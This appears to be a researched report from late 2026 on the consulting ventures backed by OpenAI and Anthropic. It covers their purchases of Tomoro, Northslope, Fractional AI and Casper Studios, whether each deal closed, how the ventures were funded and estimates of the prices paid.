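Casper also began with OpenAI's technology, but much more casually. Jay Singh worked in business development at LinkedIn, where much of his job was reading articles about competitors and explaining them to colleagues. In the summer of 2022 he heard about OpenAI through LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, and began pasting articles into Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, to get summaries. "I felt like I was cheating a little bit", he recalled in The Next Next's *AI Agency Insights with Jay Singh*. He wrote a description of a product that would do this on any web page. A designer friend turned it into a prototype, and Singh showed it to engineers he knew until one agreed to build it.

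The result was a Chrome extension that reached about 20,000 users. Singh did not consider it a big success, but it gave him something to show other founders when he offered to build AI products for them. He admits the team were not really experts at the time. They worked nights and weekends for about a year, until the business earned enough for him to leave LinkedIn, apparently in early 2024. Casper raised no outside capital.

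Articles on the sale call Singh a co-founder but don't name the others. What looks like an early website of Casper Studios lists a team of four, without identifying the founders: Singh, the designer Oscar Gonzalez, and the developers Kenley Tan and Thibault de Wit. Alongside the extension, the site offered Sean, which answered questions about a website; Carl, which wrote résumés and cover letters; and Sam, an AI "wingman" to practise flirting with.

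Casper's early customers included a large American fiction publisher, which wanted a tool to give authors feedback on their manuscripts, and a public relations agency in Singapore. By the time of the interview, which seems to date from early 2025, Singh had decided to concentrate on online creators with big audiences, some of whom earned around $10 million a year. He said start-ups did not need Casper for long because well-funded ones soon hire their own engineers, while creators had money and ideas but no technical staff. Anthropic later aimed its venture at mid-sized companies for much the same reason.

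In another, apparently later interview, Just Curious' *Intent and Quality*, Singh named hedge funds, companies owned by private equity firms, and Netflix as customers, but did not mention creators. The State of AI, summarising a report in The Information, adds Pepsi and puts Casper's staff at about a dozen consultants. Millward notes that Casper became a Select Services Partner in Anthropic's partner network in June 2026. Ode bought Casper two months later.

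Casper's best-described project is a system for a hedge fund. Casper built it in modules so that each would be useful before the next was ready. The second and third modules handled transcription, synthesis and decision support, according to the podcast notes for Just Curious' *AI That Actually Gets Used*. The first probably prepared analysts for their calls, since preparation fell from 60 minutes to 5, according to the headline of a July 2026 case study in the newsletter Proof of Work that is apparently about the same fund.

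That would be a cut of about 92%, whereas Singh usually says 80%. Both figures can be right if 80% refers to research as a whole and 92% to call preparation alone. Casper seems to be the source of both, and neither comes with any measure of whether the fund's decisions got better or worse.

Singh calls this approach "singles and doubles", after the modest hits in baseball, and advises clients to begin with a small pilot. For one client, Casper made a voice agent that interviewed employees about what was and wasn't working. Of 30 employees, 22 recorded sessions of 10 to 45 minutes. This is a quick way to find out which tasks people would like to get rid of, since a consultant would need a couple of weeks of meetings to learn the same.

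In the earlier interview, Singh said he would be happy with a business earning $5 million to $6 million a year at a 50% margin, even if it never became hugely valuable. He explained the change in his LinkedIn post about the sale, which Millward quotes, by writing that "our ambition has grown."

### Skills, connectors and context

Ode described the two firms as doing different parts of the same job. Ode builds custom systems for a client's hardest problems, while Casper sets up skills, connectors and context inside Anthropic's products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Ode Acquires Casper Studios to Expand Corporate AI Deployments* takes that list from Ode's press release and does not define the terms, but two of them have fairly specific meanings for people who work with Claude.

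A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with small programs and reference files attached, that Claude opens when a task requires it. Without one, each employee has to explain the task from scratch, and each explains it a little differently. Casper has published some of its own skills. The *Casper-Studios* page in the agentskill.sh directory lists 20, including one for analysing CSV files, a plain-text format for tables. That skill has Claude check the quality of the data and draw charts as well as answer the user's question.

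A connector links Claude to another program so that it can read from that program or act in it. Connectors generally follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic developed and OpenAI later adopted, according to Techzine. The connector gives the model a list of the operations that the other program allows and passes the model's requests to that program. With a connector to a support desk, for example, Claude can look up a customer's open complaints without anyone copying them into the chat. Vibe Index's *casper marketplace* lists a Casper tool that connects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to outside services in this way. When Anthropic bought Stainless, which makes software for producing connectors, it explained that "agents are only as capable as the systems they can reach" (Anthropic, 2026).

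Context, the looser term, means the information Claude has when it works on a request, beyond the request itself. For example, a company might promise most customers a reply within a day but one big customer a reply within two hours. Claude can't account for the exception unless someone puts it where Claude will see it. Often such information isn't written down, so a consultant has to get it from the employee who remembers it, then arrange for someone to update it when the contract changes.

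A request normally needs all three. For example, a manager might ask Claude to plan a software installation for a new client. The connector lets Claude see which consultants are free in March, the skill describes how the company lays out its plans and what to check before finishing, and the context includes the client's refusal to have work done at the end of a quarter. If any of these is missing, the plan will look fine but someone will have to redo it.

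No single job of this kind is worth a large custom project, but a company may have hundreds of them. Taylor called this the "long tail of AI engineering needs". According to The State of AI, he also told The Information that much of what companies need can be met with "the tooling that Anthropic is building on top of their models". Setting up that tooling should be cheaper than writing new software, and Anthropic maintains the underlying product, which partly answers Andrusko's worry about maintenance. The skills and context still need upkeep, but they are largely plain text, so a client's own staff can do much of it.

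This also makes Casper's work easier to do without. Anthropic's customer story *How Brainlabs gave 1k+ marketers at its media agency an AI coworker* reports that the agency's employees wrote about 400 skills themselves in four weeks. Anthropic picked the example, so most companies probably do worse. But if ordinary marketers can write skills, companies may not need to pay a consultancy to do it. An outsider could still help sort the skills out, since 400 written in a month will include duplicates, contradictions and errors. Connectors that can change records also need somebody careful to set the permissions. Singh told Just Curious that there was "huge value" in just teaching teams to use off-the-shelf tools, so Casper's business may depend on training as much as on building.

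### The work for Sphera

Ode and Casper had already divided the work in this way for at least one client, Sphera, which sells what Ode calls an operational intelligence platform. Ode built a custom internal tool for one part of Sphera's business, and Casper automated processes in customer support, consulting and project planning.

The project produced the only number in the announcement, a 70% reduction in bottlenecks from time-consuming operational tasks. TNW attributes the reduction to Ode's tool alone, while Millward presents it as the result of the two firms' joint work. TNW's version is more specific and probably closer to what Ode meant, in which case there is no figure for what Casper achieved. TNW also points out that Ode gave no baseline. It is unclear what the 70% measures, as it could refer to hours, delays or the number of tasks waiting.

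Ode put more weight on how easily the teams had worked together. Both had built in the same Claude Code set-up, so each could use the other's tools immediately. TNW says this example sums up the case for the deal. The shared set-up is an advantage because merged consultancies can spend months reconciling their methods. However, it is Anthropic's product, and many other firms in Anthropic's partner network presumably use it too. Casper stood out because Ode had already worked with it on several projects and liked the results.

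### Purchases after Casper

Hornstein, in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, called Casper the venture's first acquisition since its July launch, while TNW called it the second since May. Both are correct because the venture bought Fractional before becoming Ode.

A general news search on 6 December 2026 found no purchase by Ode after Casper. The search was not exhaustive, and a firm of Casper's size could be sold without much coverage. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French summary by AI agents dated 11 November, mentions only Fractional. Because it omits Casper, it does little to rule out a third deal. Ode's other announcements over the summer concerned partnerships and client work with companies such as the health platform PointClickCare and the accounting firm Baker Tilly, neither of which it bought.

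Ode may well buy more firms, since The Information still described hiring enough engineers as a problem for ventures of this kind in November. Ode or its investors had already worked with both of the firms it has bought so far, so the most likely candidates are other small firms that already work alongside Ode or for its investors' companies, though no report has named one.

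## Which deals closed

Anthropic's venture completed both of its purchases. OpenAI's purchase of Tomoro had probably closed by late August 2026, though nobody has published a date. There is no public evidence that the Northslope deal, agreed on 8 July, has closed.

### From talks to closing

A purchase like this usually starts with confidential talks. If the two sides roughly agree on a price, they may sign a mostly non-binding letter of intent. The buyer's lawyers and accountants then review the seller's contracts, accounts and employment terms. The three advanced deals that Reuters reported on 5 May were still somewhere in this stage, when either side can walk away fairly cheaply.

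The parties then sign a definitive agreement, which sets the price and lists the conditions that must be met before ownership passes. Government approval is a common condition. Others protect the buyer against losing what it is paying for, for example by requiring that key employees agree to stay. If the conditions aren't met by an agreed deadline, one or both sides can usually withdraw.

At closing, the buyer pays and the sellers hand over their shares. If a small private deal needs no approval, the buyer and sellers can sign and close it on the same day, so the first announcement may describe a completed purchase.

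Until closing, the buyer does not own the firm and cannot run it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026), on OpenAI's purchase of a maker of coding tools, reports that the two would remain "separate and independent companies" until regulators had approved the deal and the other closing conditions were met. The buyer of a services firm therefore can't yet send the firm's engineers to the buyer's own clients or set the fees for their work. Where competition law requires a waiting period, taking control early can lead to fines.

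Headlines often present agreed purchases as completed ones. The law firm Cooley, which advised OpenAI on the Tomoro deal, titled its notice *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, but in the text it wrote only of an "agreement to acquire" Tomoro. TNW used "buys" in its headline about Northslope, then explained in the article that the deal still needed clearance. In May, OpenAI promised that Tomoro would give the Deployment Company experienced engineers "from day one", but it expected the purchase to close "in the coming months", so the venture launched without Tomoro's staff.

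### Which approvals could apply

Three sets of rules are most likely to affect these deals. Tomoro is British, so the UK's merger control and its National Security and Investment Act could apply. The other three firms are American, and the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires notification of large purchases of American firms.

| Rules | When they apply | Must the parties notify? | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
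| UK merger control, with thresholds in force since January 2025 | The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million; or the deal gives the parties at least 25% of the supply of some product or service, or adds to such a share, and one of them has UK turnover above £10 million; or one party has at least a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK | No | Up to 40 working days |
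| UK National Security and Investment Act | The buyer's stake passes 25%, 50% or 75% in a firm doing specified work in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. There is no minimum turnover | Yes | Up to 30 working days |
| US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, with thresholds in force since February 2026 | The deal is worth more than $133.9 million. Up to $535.5 million, the buyer and the target must also be above certain sizes | Yes | Usually 30 days |

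#### Tomoro

Tomoro would almost certainly fall short of the £100 million turnover test in UK merger control. It had about 150 people in May, so it would need turnover of roughly £670,000 per person, which is very high for a consultancy. It also looks unlikely to meet the 25% share-of-supply test, because the two businesses must overlap, and OpenAI mainly sold models while Tomoro sold engineering.

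The third test fits better, as it requires no overlap and Parliament added it to catch purchases of small firms by very large ones. ChatGPT could well have a third of some UK market for AI assistants, and OpenAI's UK turnover may exceed £350 million. If so, the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's merger regulator, could have reviewed the deal. But nobody has to notify it of a merger. Many buyers send it a short private briefing instead, or close without contacting it and accept the risk of a later investigation.

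The National Security and Investment Act is stricter. If a deal requires notification and the parties close without approval, the purchase is legally void. Whether a deal requires notification depends on the kind of AI work the target does, regardless of the buyer's country or the target's size. The 2021 regulations cover AI used to identify or track objects, people or events, AI for advanced robotics, and AI for cyber security. A travel assistant for Virgin Atlantic doesn't obviously belong on that list, but "events" is a broad word and Tomoro had other clients. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definitions, so the wording that applied to Tomoro may have been different. Parties that are unsure can notify voluntarily, and many do because wrongly deciding not to notify would void the purchase.

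Slaughter and May advised OpenAI on UK competition and foreign investment law, and Travers Smith advised Tomoro on the same subjects. Neither law firm mentions a filing. OpenAI made the deal subject to "applicable regulatory approvals" without naming a regulator. If a UK approval was a condition, it was more likely national security clearance than merger clearance, because notifying a merger is voluntary in the UK.

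The parties may have filed under the UK's National Security and Investment Act even though no decision is public. The government publishes the orders it makes when it blocks a deal or attaches conditions, but not ordinary clearances. Tomoro also has offices in Singapore and Australia. Australia made notification of larger mergers compulsory in January 2026, but Tomoro's business there was probably too small for the rule to apply.

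#### Northslope

Axios reported in July that the Northslope deal was subject to "customary regulatory approvals", again without naming a regulator. The most likely source of that requirement is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US premerger notification law. OpenAI is far above the size the act requires of a buyer. A target that isn't a manufacturer generally needs assets of at least $26.8 million or annual sales of at least $267.8 million for the act to apply, unless the deal is worth more than $535.5 million. The $22 million Northslope raised in January would alone have covered most of the asset threshold.

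If this was the approval that Axios meant, the deal was worth more than $133.9 million. But "customary" is a standard word in such announcements, and the approval could have been a foreign one. Northslope had a London office and listed national security among its customers' industries, so the UK's investment rules could also have applied to its British business. US merger filings are confidential, and the authorities normally publish a notice only when they end a waiting period early.

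#### Fractional AI and Casper Studios

The announcements of the two purchases by Anthropic's venture don't mention any approval. The venture was announced on 4 May and its purchase of Fractional AI 17 days later, which is less than the usual 30-day wait after a US filing. Either the deal required no US filing, or the parties filed before the venture was public. Filing that early is possible, because parties can file based on a letter of intent and Anthropic had been in talks with its investors since at least March.

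Fractional could have cost more than $133.9 million without its buyer having to file. For deals below $535.5 million, the filing requirement also depends on the buyer's size, and the rules for measuring that size can leave out the cash that a newly formed company will spend on the purchase. If no single investor controlled the new venture, it might have been too small to have to file, even with $1.5 billion promised to it.

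Casper had about a dozen consultants, so a price above the threshold would have been more than $11 million per consultant.

The United States also reviews foreign investment, through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Both ventures have foreign investors, such as SoftBank in OpenAI's and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC in Anthropic's. The committee mainly reviews foreign control and minority stakes that carry special rights in sensitive businesses. OpenAI controls its own venture, and nothing suggests that GIC has such rights in Ode. A filing is possible for any of the three American firms, but no report mentions one.

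### Did Tomoro close?

The best evidence that the acquisition closed is Slaughter and May's use of the past tense. In May, OpenAI wrote that the acquisition "will bring" about 150 engineers and deployment specialists to the Deployment Company "from day one". Cooley copied the sentence almost word for word and kept the future tense. Travers Smith wrote that the deal "will provide" the staff and was still subject to closing conditions. Slaughter and May also used OpenAI's sentence, but changed the verb to "brought", dropped "from day one", and mentioned no outstanding conditions.

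Someone at Slaughter and May seems to have edited the sentence deliberately, and the firm's lawyers would know whether the deal had closed because they advised OpenAI on the UK approvals. The notice is undated but was online by 26 August 2026, which fits the timetable. If the government had accepted a national security notification on the day of the announcement, its 30 working days to review the deal would have ended in late June, and a closing in July or August would match OpenAI's "coming months".

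Still, this is one verb in a short notice advertising the law firm's work, so we can say only that the deal probably closed. Law firms like to describe their deals as finished, and the notice gives no closing date and cites no regulator's decision.

The UK company register could show whether the Tomoro deal closed. Companies House's *Company Overview for TOMORO AI LTD (15208678)* shows a private company incorporated on 13 October 2023, but that version dates from June 2024, almost two years before the deal. Companies must report when a person or company loses significant control over them, and new owners often replace directors as well. Tomoro must also file a yearly confirmation statement, reporting any change in its shareholders. Companies House gave 12 October as the date of the first one, with two weeks to file. If Tomoro kept to that cycle, the statement due in late October 2026 should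 show who owned it by then.

### What followed for Northslope

Much less is known about whether the Northslope deal closed. Axios and TNW described an agreement that still needed approval, and neither OpenAI nor Northslope is known to have announced the closing since. No notice from the deal's lawyers has appeared that refers to it in the past tense.

The lack of a closing announcement for Northslope is weak evidence that the deal hasn't closed, because OpenAI does not seem to have announced Tomoro's closing either. A US filing made soon after signing would normally have cleared by late August, unless the authorities asked for more information. Such a request can add months, but nobody has reported one, and Northslope was a small firm in a market with many competitors. The deal had had five months to close by early December, and more likely than not it has, but this is a guess based on normal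 timetables. It could also be waiting on a foreign regulator or have fallen through without an announcement.

### Fractional AI and Casper Studios

On 21 May the buyers "announced the acquisition" of Fractional AI in a joint release, which Blackstone posted on its website. That phrase alone could describe a deal that was signed but not yet closed. SiliconANGLE reported the same day that the venture "has acquired" the firm, but journalists use that phrase loosely too. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Fractional, mentioned no outstanding approvals or conditions in its own notice. It also repeated that Fractional's engineers would work with Anthropic's "from day one", but this proves little because OpenAI used the same words.

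Later evidence that the deal closed is much stronger. On 15 July Hellman & Friedman, one of the owners, described Fractional as "acquired in May 2026". By then Fractional's chief executive and technology chief were doing the same jobs at Ode. Only the exact day in May is uncertain, and the 21st is the natural assumption, since the parties seem to have signed and closed before announcing the deal.

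Ode announced its purchase of Casper on 20 August, and PYMNTS reported from the release that Ode "has acquired" the firm. Millward also described both of Ode's deals in the past tense. Casper's lawyers at Morrison Foerster mentioned no conditions. Their notice lists eight people with their fields, such as tax or employment law, but no antitrust specialist. This is consistent with a deal too small to need approval, although a specialist could have helped without being credited.

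There is no statement about Casper like the July one about Fractional, so its status can be judged only from how people described the deal when Ode announced it. TNW noted that Ode did not say whether Casper's staff were joining. This leaves open what happened to the team, but it is not a reason to doubt that Ode owns the company.

### The four deals in early December 2026

| Deal | Announced | Approval needed | Status | Main evidence |
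|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoro | 11 May, as an agreement | Yes, but OpenAI named no regulator and no filing is public | Probably closed by 26 August, date unknown | Slaughter and May wrote that the deal "brought" the staff over |
| Northslope | 8 July, as an agreement | Yes, but no regulator named and no filing public | Not shown to have closed | Axios reported in July that approvals were outstanding |
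| Fractional AI | 21 May, as an acquisition | None mentioned | Closed in May | Hellman & Friedman confirmed the month in July |
| Casper Studios | 20 August, as a completed purchase | None mentioned | Closed by 20 August, according to Ode | PYMNTS reported Ode's release, and Morrison Foerster mentioned no conditions |

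## The ventures' capital and the prices they paid

The Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion and Ode with about $1.5 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed what it paid for Tomoro or Northslope, so comparing the money raised with the money spent requires estimates. Even by high estimates, the four known purchases appear to have used only a small part of either venture's capital.

### Who funded the Deployment Company

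OpenAI counted 19 partners in its May announcement but named 15: 12 financial firms, led by TPG, and the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. The other four may include Dragoneer Investment Group, which TahawulTech's *OpenAI finalises joint venture to support AI deployments* (2026) lists as a partner, citing Bloomberg.

OpenAI did not break down the $4 billion by investor. Under the plan that Reuters described in March, TPG would put in the most, and TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield would each get a board seat. C# Corner's *OpenAI Launches “OpenAI Deployment Company”* puts Brookfield's investment at $500 million, but C# Corner is a site for programmers and a weak source for investment figures. If both reports are right, TPG and Brookfield together supplied more than $1 billion.

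The consultancies are unusual investors because the venture will compete with them for work. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) offers two explanations, which could both be true. The generous one is that they will learn about OpenAI's plans and pass the knowledge on to clients, and the cynical one is that OpenAI got them to help pay for their own replacement.

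OpenAI also put in its own money, initially $500 million with an option to add $1 billion later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*, which relayed a Financial Times report from before the launch. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, repeated both figures after the funding closed. If the $500 million was on top of the outside money, outside investors supplied about eight-ninths of the initial cash. OpenAI still has control, partly because it was to hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, and partly because of the value the investors agreed to place on the company before they invested.

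### What share the outside investors got

The company's pre-money valuation, its value before the new investment, was $10 billion. Adding $4 billion of new money makes it worth $14 billion on paper, so the new investors' share is 4/14, or about 29%. If the $10 billion had already included the new money, their share would be 4/10, or 40%.

The better-sourced reports support the 29% figure. Reuters called the $10 billion a pre-money valuation in March, as did Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026). In May, Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners*, citing Bloomberg, described the $10 billion as excluding committed capital. Axios added the $4 billion raised and put $14 billion in its headline. Other reports suggest the second reading. TahawulTech wrote that the venture raised more than $4 billion "to value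 the new company at $10 billion", and C# Corner gives only a valuation of about $10 billion.

The outside investors' exact share depends on whether OpenAI's own $500 million was part of the $4 billion. If it was, they have 25%. If it was additional, they have 4/14.5, or just under 28%, which would fall to about 26% if OpenAI used its whole option at the same valuation. OpenAI raised "more than" $4 billion, so all of these figures would be slightly higher.

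OpenAI's venture was valued at $10 billion before anyone invested, although it had almost no history. The figure presumably reflects what OpenAI brought to the venture, such as its name, its engineers and early knowledge of its models, none of which has a market price to check against. The investors had less reason than usual to dispute the valuation, though, because most of their return did not depend on the size of their share.

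### How preferred and common equity divide a poor result

Reuters reported on 23 March that OpenAI was offering preferred equity with a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, well above what such shares usually pay (Vinn and Hu, 2026). Preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders. Axios reported in May that the final deal included the guarantee and, in exchange, capped the investors' profits. OpenAI mentioned neither term in its announcement.

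The Next Web adds that the investors are committing their money for five years and that the 17.5% return is annual. It does not say whether the return is paid out each year or builds up until the end. On $4 billion, the investors would be owed a total of about $8.96 billion over the five years if the return compounds annually, or $7.5 billion if it does not compound.

The table below shows what outside investors would get if they had put in $4 billion for 4/14 of the company and the whole company were sold after five years. It assumes that preferred holders can choose between their guaranteed amount and their 4/14 share, that the 17.5% compounds, and that the holders receive nothing before the sale.

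| Sale price of the company | Common equity | Preferred equity, money back only | Preferred equity, 17.5% a year | Shortfall against the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0.86 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $5.96 billion |
| $6 billion | $1.71 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion | $2.96 billion |
| $14 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $8.96 billion | None |
| $40 billion | $11.43 billion | $11.43 billion | Up to $11.43 billion, depending on the cap | None |

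In the $6 billion case, the company has lost more than half its paper value. If the investors held common shares, they would lose 57% of their money. With preferred shares and the 17.5% return, they would receive the entire $6 billion, a gain of 50%, and OpenAI's own shares would be worth nothing.

The last column matters because preferred shares alone cannot pay out money that a company does not have. A guarantee gives investors more protection only if somebody else will cover the shortfall. The Next Web reports that OpenAI would do so, which in the $6 billion case would require almost $3 billion. If that is correct, the investors are taking a risk more on OpenAI than on its services venture, and OpenAI expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026.

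The investors' 4/14 share would be worth more than the guaranteed amount only if the company sold for more than about $31 billion, and the cap would eventually limit their gains above that price, though no report gives its level. Below that price, they get the same guaranteed amount whether the venture does well or only moderately, so their investment is closer to a high-interest loan than to owning 29% of a business.

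It would also be an expensive loan. The Next Web calculates that 17.5% of $4 billion is $700 million a year. The Deployment Company has a few hundred engineers. If it has 300, it would need about $2.3 million in profit per engineer each year to pay that from its own earnings, far more than any consultancy makes. Vinn and Hu's source expected the venture to become profitable by charging for its work, taking a share of revenue from products it builds for customers, and co-owning new ones. The last two could grow without more engineers, but they would probably take years.

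OpenAI could have raised the $4 billion at a lower cost elsewhere, as it had raised $110 billion from investors in February. The extra cost makes more sense as payment for access to the private equity firms' portfolio companies. If the same firms would have accepted 10% a year, the additional 7.5 percentage points cost OpenAI $300 million a year, or $150,000 for each of the 2,000 or so businesses that its partners sponsor. That is quite reasonable if a large share of those businesses become customers, but very expensive if only a few dozen do.

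Some private equity firms still declined to invest. Thoma Bravo, a large buyer of software companies, turned down both ventures after its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned their long-term profits. Other investors told Vinn and Hu that big private equity firms could already deal with OpenAI and Anthropic directly without committing capital.

### Ode's $1.5 billion

Anthropic offered private equity firms less protection and still found investors. In March one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic was offering common equity, and Vinn and Hu's sources said it guaranteed no minimum return. Neither Anthropic's announcement in May nor the one from Hellman & Friedman and its partners in July describes the final share terms, so these may differ from the March offer.

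Neither announcement gives an amount of money. The $1.5 billion figure for Anthropic's venture comes from the Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2026), citing that report, calls it "committed capital", meaning money investors have promised and may hand over in stages. *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture With Wall Street* (Small, 2026) repeats the Journal's figures for the four biggest investors, which leave about $450 million for the other five.

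| Investor | Reported commitment | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $300 million | 20% |
| Blackstone | About $300 million | 20% |
| Hellman & Friedman | About $300 million | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | $150 million | 10% |
| General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia Capital | About $450 million together, by subtraction | 30% |

The five smaller investors therefore put in an average of $90 million each. Anthropic listed Goldman Sachs with the founding partners in May, but the July release listed it with the wider group of investors. Goldman is the only firm that backed both ventures, and it is an underwriter of Anthropic's planned share offering.

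Fortune correctly describes the $1.5 billion as investment in Ode, since the Journal's breakdown lists the amount each investor was putting in. Some reports treat it as Ode's valuation. ICT Business, for example, expected the company "to reach a value of about $1.5 billion".

Ode's valuation would equal the $1.5 billion invested if every investor got shares in proportion to its cash. It would be higher if Anthropic got extra shares for contributing its name and its engineers' help. For example, if Anthropic's $300 million bought 40% of Ode instead of 20%, the other investors' $1.2 billion would have bought the remaining 60%, and Ode would be worth $2 billion. Neither announcement includes the ownership split.

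If the shares follow the cash, Anthropic owns a fifth of Ode, its services venture, and Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman together own two fifths. OpenAI owns most of the Deployment Company. Ode's investors would also share losses more evenly. If Ode spent all $1.5 billion and was then sold for $750 million, common shareholders would lose half their investment, so Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each get back $150 million of their $300 million. If the Deployment Company did equally badly, OpenAI could lose its whole investment and owe billions more.

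This difference might affect how the two ventures buy firms. Ode's investors lose money directly if it overpays. The Deployment Company's investors have less reason to object to a high price, because they don't lose money directly as long as the guarantee holds. OpenAI, which controls the Deployment Company, does have a strong reason to object.

### What is known about the prices

OpenAI's announcement of the Tomoro purchase gives no price, and *Tomoro acquired by OpenAI* (2026), from the deal tracker SignalBase, lists the amount as undisclosed. The $4 billion in some headlines about Tomoro is the capital of the whole venture. Axios reported that the terms of the Northslope deal were not disclosed. Hellman & Friedman's July release confirms the purchase of Fractional AI but gives no price.

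Company accounts may eventually reveal Tomoro's sale price or revenue. According to Companies House, its first accounts ran to 5 April 2025, more than a year before the sale. Accounts for the following year would normally be due in January 2027. They might mention the sale as a later event, but the buyer's accounts are more likely to give the price. Tomoro's revenue may also be missing, because small British companies have been able to leave the profit and loss account out of their public filings.

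If OpenAI goes public, it will have to disclose much more about its finances, including purchases large enough to matter to investors. The purchase of a 150-person firm may be too small to require disclosure.

Anthropic has filed to go public, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, may not give the price of Fractional AI, because the buyer was Ode, a standalone company. If Anthropic owns about a fifth of Ode, it would normally record that stake as a single investment, without listing what Ode bought. It would have to include Ode's purchases in its own accounts if it controlled Ode, but even then companies often group small purchases together.

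Even a disclosed price for a services firm can be ambiguous. Buyers usually worry that the staff will leave, so they often hold back part of the payment. In an earn-out, the sellers get more money later if the firm meets agreed targets, such as a level of revenue. Buyers may also pay partly in their own shares, which employees lose if they leave too soon. A $150 million deal might consist of $90 million in cash at closing, $30 million in shares and an earn-out of up to $30 million. A newspaper could fairly report the price as $90 million, $120 million or $150 million.

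Paying in shares would be especially attractive to the Deployment Company. At a valuation of $14 billion, it could pay $100 million by issuing new shares equal to about 0.7% of the company, without spending any of its $4 billion. OpenAI has not said how it paid for Tomoro, so the venture may have spent less cash on the purchase than the full price.

### Estimating the four prices

Multiplying a firm's staff by a price per head gives a rough estimate of its purchase price. Tomoro had about 150 people and Casper about a dozen. The estimates below assume 100 people each for Northslope and Fractional AI, a round number chosen only for this calculation.

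The price per head is harder to estimate. Accenture's purchase of Faculty would be the best comparison, but without a confirmed price for it, the three rates below are assumptions. At $250,000 a head, the buyer pays a little more than a forward deployed engineer's annual salary, which is roughly what it might pay to avoid a long recruitment process. At $1 million, it is also paying for customers, methods and a team that works well together. At $2.5 million, it expects very fast growth or is bidding against a rival.

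| Estimated price | At $250,000 a head | At $1 million a head | At $2.5 million a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoro (150 people) | $38 million | $150 million | $375 million |
| Northslope (100 assumed) | $25 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| Both, as a share of $4 billion | 1.6% | 6.3% | 15.6% |
| Fractional AI (100 assumed) | $25 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| Casper Studios (12 people) | $3 million | $12 million | $30 million |
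| Both, as a share of $1.5 billion | 1.9% | 7.5% | 18.7% |

Two checks suggest that the lowest estimate for Northslope is too low and that the true price was somewhere between the middle and highest estimates. The first is based on the $22 million that the firm raised in January. Investors in such a round often get between 10% and 25% of the company, which would have made Northslope worth between $88 million and $220 million. Its owners are unlikely to have sold for less than that six months later, with the business still growing. The second is based on the approval that the deal needed. If that was a US merger filing, the price was above $133.9 million.

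The only other clue to Casper's price is Jay Singh's old target for the business, which implied a profit of up to $3 million a year. At ten times annual profit, a buyer would pay about $30 million, the same as the highest estimate. But that profit was only a target, and if Casper earned half as much, the same method gives $15 million or less.

### Whether the deals could have used most of the capital

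Reuters' sources expected the ventures to spend most of their capital on buying services firms. Axios later described the Deployment Company's $4 billion as money "to fund acquisitions", a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

The known deals are far too small to have used more than half of either venture's capital. To spend more than half of its $4 billion on the assumed 250 people at Tomoro and Northslope, OpenAI's venture would have had to pay more than $8 million per person. Ode would have had to pay about $6.7 million for each person at Fractional and Casper. AI developers sometimes pay that much for a leading researcher, but Ode and the Deployment Company were buying whole teams, including engineers, consultants, and design, sales and administrative staff. Only a large error in the headcounts would change this result. If Northslope had 300 people instead of 100, OpenAI's venture would still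 have had to pay more than $4.4 million per person.

Salaries would not have used up the money either. If the Deployment Company employed 300 engineers at a total cost of $400,000 each, it would spend $120 million a year, or 3% of its capital, and customers' fees would cover at least some of that.

So Reuters' sources were either wrong or, more likely, describing a plan for several years. The private equity firms' five-year commitment fits a plan of that length. Reports on both ventures also call the money "committed", so investors may not yet have handed over all of it. The timing matters a good deal for the Deployment Company, because if the guaranteed return has applied to the full $4 billion since May, it costs about $1.9 million a day whether or not the venture has found anything to buy.

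That would put pressure on OpenAI to buy more firms, or much bigger ones. At $1 million per employee, half of the $4 billion would buy firms with a total of 2,000 employees, or about 13 firms the size of Tomoro.

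## How many engineers and consultants each venture absorbed

The two firms that OpenAI's venture agreed to buy had about 270 staff in total, and the two that Anthropic's venture bought probably had between 55 and 100. Nobody has published how many people changed employer in any of the four deals, so these totals come from counts made at other times, mostly before the sales.

### Absorbed, hired and lent staff

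A venture can get staff by buying a firm, hiring people itself, or borrowing them from OpenAI or Anthropic. News reports often combine all three groups into one number, which makes the purchases look bigger than they were.

Suppose a venture buys a firm of 100 people, hires another 40 and borrows 20 engineers from its parent. It can truthfully tell a journalist that it has 160 people, but if the journalist writes that the purchase brought in 160, the figure is 60% too high. The borrowed engineers aren't new to the parent, since they were already helping its customers. When they go back, the venture shrinks to 140 people even though no one has resigned.

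The headcounts are also hard to compare because some sources count only engineers, while others count every employee, including recruiters and accountants. Reuters' sources in May referred to engineers and consultants together.

### The Deployment Company

The best figure for any of the four firms is OpenAI's estimate for Tomoro. In May, OpenAI expected the purchase to bring "approximately 150" forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists. It did not define "deployment specialist" or say how many people held each job. These specialists probably plan projects and train the customer's employees, in which case fewer than 150 of the new staff write software. Tomoro was growing quickly, so it may have had a few more people by the time the deal closed, unless the sale caused some to leave.

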